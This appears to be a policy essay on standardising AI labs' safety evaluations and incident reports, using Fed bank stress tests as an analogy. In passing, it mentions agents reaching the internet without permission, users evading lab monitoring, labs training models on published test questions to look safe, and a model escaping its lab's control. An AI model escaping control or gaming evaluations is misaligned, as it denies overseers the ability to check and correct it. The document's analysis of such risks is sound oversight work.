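Even results from the same test are hard to compare without details of each evaluation. According to Anterola and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute first reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the simulated attack on a company network in three runs out of ten, but in a later evaluation the figure was six. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved models' results by up to 59%.

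A common format should therefore include the token limit, the tools the model could use, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%. If two equally capable models had ten runs each and eight successes between them, their results would differ by chance at least as much as those of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview about 17% of the time.

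Incident reports need common definitions even more. If one lab reports every time an agent reaches the internet without permission, and another reports only the cases that did damage, the first will look worse because it is more open. Estimates of harm now rest largely on guesses. Anterola and colleagues expect the reports that EU and Californian law require to improve those estimates, but that will work only if labs count the same things.

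A common format takes little effort and saves labs from describing the same incident differently to each regulator. Banks raised a similar problem when the Fed proposed to base its stress test on data from 30 September, while two other regulators use 31 December. The Bank Policy Institute (2026) and five other business groups told the Fed that banks would have to run two processes, which would take staff away from more important work on risk. These groups had an interest in lighter rules, but their objection could also apply to AI labs, where the same people may well both fill in forms and look for dangers.

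The format could still narrow what labs look for. If a form has boxes only for biology, cyberattacks and AI research, staff may not look for other risks, so it should also have a box for what else the lab looked for and what it found.

### Common floors and common tests

A common floor for how safe a model must be is separate from a common test of whether it meets that floor. Anterola and colleagues' cyber floor combines the two by requiring every lab to use a specific simulated network, which makes the floor easy to check but risks giving the labs a shared blind spot.

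For biological weapons, they judge possible tests by whether better models could still score higher, whether outsiders have validated the test, and whether it measures something that matters for real harm. The table shows four of these tests.

| Test | Who uses it | Suitability as a common test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on practical virology, by the non-profit SecureBio | OpenAI and Anthropic | Validated, but covers only one stage of an attack |
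| Solving problems that come up in laboratory work | OpenAI | Still has room for higher scores, but needs wider use |
| Predicting what genetic sequences do | Anthropic | Relevant to new weapons, but only an early sign of danger |
| Trials of how much a model helps people write laboratory protocols | Anthropic | Most relevant, but not standardised, and outsiders can't repeat them |

The virology questions are the most widely used test, but the protocol trials measure real danger better, so the number of labs using a test is a poor guide to its quality. The comparer could require the virology questions as a minimum and also ask each lab to show, using its own test, that its model doesn't greatly help beginners. Someone would then have to judge whether each lab's test was good enough.

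Advocates of a single test can reply that this judgement leaves room for favouritism. The Fed applies the same models to every bank for a similar reason. *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (2022) points out that the tested banks include investment banks and large regional banks, so models tailored to each might forecast more accurately. A fair compromise for labs is to ask all of them the same question but accept different kinds of evidence. For instance, a developer that publishes its models' weights could show what its model does after someone removes the safeguards.

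### What variety costs

A lab that can choose its tests can influence the result. Suppose a model is dangerous, and a lab can pick from five reasonable tests, each with an independent 20% chance of missing the danger. If the lab runs all five and reports only the most reassuring, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being able to report a clean result.

The obvious remedy is to make labs register their tests in advance and report all the results, but this might lead some labs to run fewer tests. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) analyses a bank that can build several risk models and choose which to show its regulator. If the regulator monitors the bank to find the others, the bank produces less information. The paper concludes that close monitoring is best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from the extra information, so this risk may apply to labs between those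 extremes. Requiring full reporting for the tests a lab uses to justify a release, while giving it more freedom in early research, could limit this risk.

Variety also makes audits take longer. If five labs each use their own tests in three areas, an auditor who needs three weeks to understand and check each test would take 45 weeks. With one common test per area, the work would take nine. Anterola and colleagues list other things an auditor would have to measure, such as how often a lab accepts a false identity and how often users get around its monitoring. Labs could standardise many of these measurements without limiting where they look for new dangers.

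Small developers would find it hardest to design their own tests. A trial that costs $1 million takes 10% of yearly revenue at a company that earns $10 million, but 0.2% at one that earns $500 million. It makes sense to let small developers use a common test and ask for original work only from the labs with the most capable models. A small developer with a very capable model would still need more than the common test, and perhaps help paying for the extra work.

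Some variety reflects bad work, which may be true of some of the differences between banks' models. If a lab can't say what its unusual test finds that the common one misses, there is little to lose by making it switch.

### When one biological test gives a worse result

The invented example of the five labs can show how these choices affect a lab with an unusual test. Suppose someone compares the labs before Lab E gives up its trial. Four labs ask their models the same written questions about biology, and all four get reassuring results. Lab E has asked 40 beginners to attempt a harmless laboratory procedure, half of them with its model's help. Nine of the 20 with help succeed, compared with three of the 20 without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

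If the comparer ranks the labs by their results, Lab E comes last. Its easiest way to move up is to replace the trial with the written questions, which would not make its model any safer. The other labs have no reason to try Lab E's method, since they might get the same bad result. Ranking the labs by their methods could put Lab E first, but only if the graders understood why its trial was better.

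Suppose the comparer instead requires every lab, at minimum, to ask the written questions and add safeguards if the score is too high. Lab E adds the questions, passes, and can keep its trial. But it gets no reward for keeping the trial, and its lawyers may dislike having a record of a danger it wasn't required to look for. A stricter minimum could require safeguards after any good evidence of danger. Lab E would then have to restrict its model while the other four kept selling theirs, so it would lose customers because of the trial.

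To find out why the results differ, the comparer could have Lab E give its model the written questions and have Lab A, one of the other labs, run the trial on its own model.

| Lab E's model on the written questions | Lab A's model in the trial | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of danger | Helps beginners a lot | The written questions miss a danger in both models |
| No sign of danger | Helps little | Lab E's model is better at practical coaching, which the questions don't measure |
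| Danger | Helps little | Lab E's model is more dangerous, and both tests can show it |
| Danger | Helps beginners a lot | The questions detect the danger in one model but miss it in the other |

Lab E now has a reason to keep its trial and document it well, because the comparer needs the trial to settle the question. But 20 beginners in each group are too few to rule out a fluke, so the comparer should repeat it. The inquiry could take months, and in the meantime the comparer could ask all five labs to use the same temporary safeguards, so that Lab E doesn't lose customers to the others for having tested more thoroughly. But if Lab E's result was a fluke, all five labs would have restricted their models unnecessarily.

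### Published and secret tests

A comparer also has to decide how much of a test to reveal. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse this decision for a bank that can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imprecise estimate from its model. The bank wants to buy the risky asset even when this is bad for society. It passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and also suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

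If the regulator reveals its estimate first, the bank will buy any risky asset that is going to pass, including one it knows to be bad. Leitner and Williams call this gaming the test. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to weigh the danger of failing:

expected gain = chance of passing × profit − chance of failing × cost of failing

This deters it from buying bad assets, which will probably fail. But it may also avoid some good ones, because the regulator's model might underrate them.

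In an example with invented numbers, a bank can submit one good loan and one bad loan for testing. It earns €1 million for each loan that passes and loses €3 million for each that fails, so it submits a loan only if the chance of passing is at least 75%. The good loan has a 60% chance of passing a strict test and an 80% chance of passing an easier one. For the bad loan, the chances are 10% and 40%. The good loan is worth 1 to society, and the bad one does harm of 3. A second, reckless bank has the same choices but doesn't mind failing, so it always submits both loans.

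| Test | Benefit to society from the cautious bank | Benefit from both banks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and strict | 0 | 0.3 |
| Secret and easier | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Published and strict | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Published and easier | −0.4 | −0.8 |

If the regulator tests only the cautious bank, a secret, easier test is best because it leads the bank to make the good loan and avoid the bad one. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can freely adjust the pass mark. With both banks, an easier test lets through too many of the reckless bank's bad loans, while a secret strict test deters the cautious bank from making good ones. Publishing the strict test is then best, because the cautious bank can see when a good loan will pass. In general, disclosure is better if banks differ enough and the regulator must use one pass mark for all.

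The regulator can also tell the bank only part of what it knows, such as whether its estimate is above a certain level. The final version, Leitner and Williams (2023), adds that some disclosure may be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk or capital shortfalls are not very costly.

By this argument, the large differences between AI labs favour disclosure if all labs face the same pass mark. But a lab can train a model on published questions until the model gives reassuring answers, whereas a bank can't use the Fed's formula to change how its borrowers behave. A comparer could therefore publish which dangers it tests for, the general method and the pass mark, but keep the questions secret and change them regularly. It could publish retired questions so that outsiders could look for mistakes.

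Complete secrecy would be a mistake. According to *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), if a regulator reveals too little, banks don't understand what it is worried about and can't prepare. The paper also suggests that most banks may pass stress tests because the regulator has told them just enough to choose the right level of risk. So a test that every lab passes isn't necessarily too easy.

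Keeping the Fed's stress-test models secret didn't stop banks from gaming the tests either. Michael Barr of the Fed recounts in a 2025 speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, that in the late 2010s some banks bought cheap short-term protection against a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenarios. This cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but renewing the protection in a real downturn would have become far too expensive. The banks could do this without the Fed's equations because they could guess what kind of crisis it would test. A comparer should therefore vary the kind of danger it tests for as well as the questions.

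Examples can also make firms more alike. The Fed illustrated its stress-test models with hypothetical loan portfolios. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) warns that too many banks might copy those portfolios because they could be more certain how the Fed would treat them. If someone comparing the labs' frameworks published one model answer on safeguards, labs might adopt it for the same reason. Publishing several quite different examples would be safer.

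Openness lets outsiders correct mistakes, which is one reason Christopher Waller, another Fed governor, supported publishing the Fed's models. Barr replied that the Fed should first have asked whether to publish at all, because it couldn't take the details back. That is a good reason for a new comparer to start cautiously, since it can publish more later.

### Rankings and the number of comparers

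Rankings attract attention, put pressure on labs that do badly, and are easy for customers and journalists to understand. But Dogra and Rhee (2017), in *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, show how publishing results can make banks more alike even when none of them is cheating. Because a regulator sometimes mistakes a sound bank for a risky one, banks choose assets that the regulator considers safe. In their model, the regulator is always better off publishing once it has the results, but it would have been better off committing in advance to publish only some of the time. Anyone comparing labs' frameworks should likewise decide what to publish before seeing any results.

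The comparer could publish detailed findings and whether each lab meets the floor, without ranking the labs. A lab that fell short would still be embarrassed, but Lab E would not come last for using a harder test. Journalists could make their own rankings from the findings, so this would weaken the pressure but not remove it. Rankings do less harm on measures where everyone agrees what is better, such as how quickly labs report incidents. The comparer could instead keep the grades secret, as American nuclear utilities did, but then bad performers would face no pressure from the public.

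Having several comparers makes it less likely that one organisation's blind spot spreads to every lab. But it costs more, and labs may look for the most lenient auditor, as banks did with rating agencies before 2008. To prevent this, a regulator could choose each lab's auditor from an approved list. Labs could also submit their data once, in the common format, and several comparers could assess it using different criteria. This would keep most of the saving from having a single comparer without requiring everyone to accept its judgement.

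### Binding results or questions

Barr proposed in September 2025 that the Fed stop using stress tests to set banks' capital requirements. Since 2020, a bank's loss in the test had directly helped determine its requirement. Barr thought this had made it harder for the Fed to take account of a bank's particular circumstances. Under his alternative, ordinary rules would set the requirement. It would be about the current minimum buffer of 2.5% for most banks and higher for the largest ones with a lot of trading. Supervisors would still run the tests and publish each bank's results, but mainly to find weaknesses. They could try several scenarios and change their models quickly.

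Barr accepted that capital requirements would then fit individual banks less well, so he wanted the Fed to be able to impose an individual requirement in exceptional cases.

The industry disliked the idea. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute called it "poor policy and not consistent with the law", according to Banking Dive. In a letter to the Fed, the institute argued that banks have a right to know the rules and comment on changes because the tests impose binding requirements. The Fed had proposed to ask for comments only on larger changes, such as one that moved any bank's capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points. The institute objected that small changes can add up. Three changes of 0.15 points each would fall below that limit but together cost a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets $2.25 billion in capital. 鲍 reports that under the final rules, the Fed still asks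 for comments only on major changes.

This fairness argument is strong as long as the results are binding, but much weaker against Barr's alternative, which would remove the legal reason for publishing the models. Banks would still have some reason to worry, because supervisors could use a secret test to justify a requirement for an individual bank. A right to see the reasons and appeal would help. Senator Elizabeth Warren rejected the wish for predictability itself: "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." She has a point about the scenarios, but banks can reasonably expect to know what will happen if they fail the test.

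In February 2026, Barr said in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that his fear that public comments would make the Fed's stress test stagnate was already coming true, because the Fed was freezing banks' buffers at old levels. A single freeze during a change of system is weak evidence of lasting stagnation. Another delay in 2027 or later would be stronger evidence.

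The best candidates for binding rules on AI labs are duties that don't depend on a particular theory of danger. Rules could require labs to report incidents, let outsiders test their models and protect the weights of the most capable ones. Whoever compares the frameworks could turn most other findings into questions for the labs, and change the questions as models change. A lab might ignore them, so the group asking would probably need a regulator's backing, as the inspectors of American nuclear plants had.

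### Looking beyond the common list

Almost no lab commits in its framework to searching for unknown dangers, so a comparer could give credit for finding a risk that no other lab lists. Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner made a similar proposal to reward banks for being different, but this credit would reward discovery rather than difference itself. Labs might respond by renaming old problems or keeping a finding secret until the next grading. To discourage this, the comparer could give credit only if someone reproduced the danger in another model, and give more if the lab had warned the others promptly.

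The lab would also need some protection, because it will be tempted not to look for new dangers if reporting one leads straight to a fine or a lower grade. A regulator could promise not to penalise a lab merely for finding a danger, as long as the lab reported it quickly and acted on it. The promise should not cover a lab that hid the danger or released the model anyway.

Labs could also run their tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. This lets labs keep their different tests and shows directly what each test can find. But if every lab tested all the others, five labs would need 20 evaluations and twelve would need 132. If each lab instead tested one other, chosen at random every year, twelve labs would need only 12 evaluations a year.

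Apart from the cost, a lab may not want to give a competitor early access to an unreleased model, and the competitor might exaggerate what it found. An independent organisation could hold the tests and run them on all the models, which would also stop labs from training on each other's questions. But its staff would need to understand many methods, and any mistake in how they ran the tests could affect every lab. Each lab could check for such mistakes by running its own test on its own model and comparing its result with the organisation's.

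### A simple backstop

Banks' leverage ratio limits borrowing without relying on anyone's estimate of risk. A rough equivalent for AI would be a staged release, in which every new leading model goes to a limited number of customers for the first four weeks, whatever the tests show. A lab couldn't avoid the delay by choosing a lenient test, and if all the labs' tests had missed the same danger, someone might discover it before millions of people had access.

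The delay would also apply to harmless models, so it would give labs no incentive to make a model safer. Nor would it work for every danger. A lab can't stage the release of published weights, because the first people to receive them can copy them. A model may also escape the lab's control before any release. To guard against such an escape, the lab would need to limit what its models can do internally, whether or not it has found them dangerous.

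Simple rules are also easy to loosen. In November 2025, the Fed relaxed a version of the leverage ratio for the largest American banks, aiming to help the market for US government bonds. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Barr (2025) doubted that it would help and objected that it reduced the capital required at their banking subsidiaries by $219 billion and weakened the rule as a backstop. Labs and governments will have similar reasons to shorten a four-week delay, especially if a competitor abroad doesn't have one.

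### Decisions the new bodies still face

The organisations now being set up, or taking on new powers, have different strengths, so they shouldn't all do the same job.

| Body or agreement | What it could do first | Important decision still open |
|---|---|---|
| The labs' planned Standards Authority | Agree on report formats and definitions | Whether to test models itself, and whether certified auditors may use different methods |
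| White House Accord | Require outside auditors to report what they did not test | Whether all six companies will have the same minimum standards |
| New York's new office | Publish findings on each lab without an overall order | How to compare labs in its yearly reports |
| EU AI Office | Investigate unexplained differences, using its power to demand information and test models | When to accept a lab's own test instead of a more common one |

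The Standards Authority's decision about which audit methods to accept may be the hardest to reverse, because auditors whose methods it doesn't accept may leave the field. It could require auditors to be independent and competent, and ask them to show that their methods find known problems, instead of prescribing a method. Smaller developers should also have a say in the standards, since the three largest labs would otherwise write standards that their competitors might not be able to afford to meet.

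The companies in the White House Accord have less time, because they are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Under the Accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's own board. If all six companies overlook the same danger, it will be hard for anyone to notice unless the contracts also let auditors share their methods and main findings with some outside body. The companies could allow this without publishing trade secrets, but as far as public reporting shows, they haven't said whether they will.
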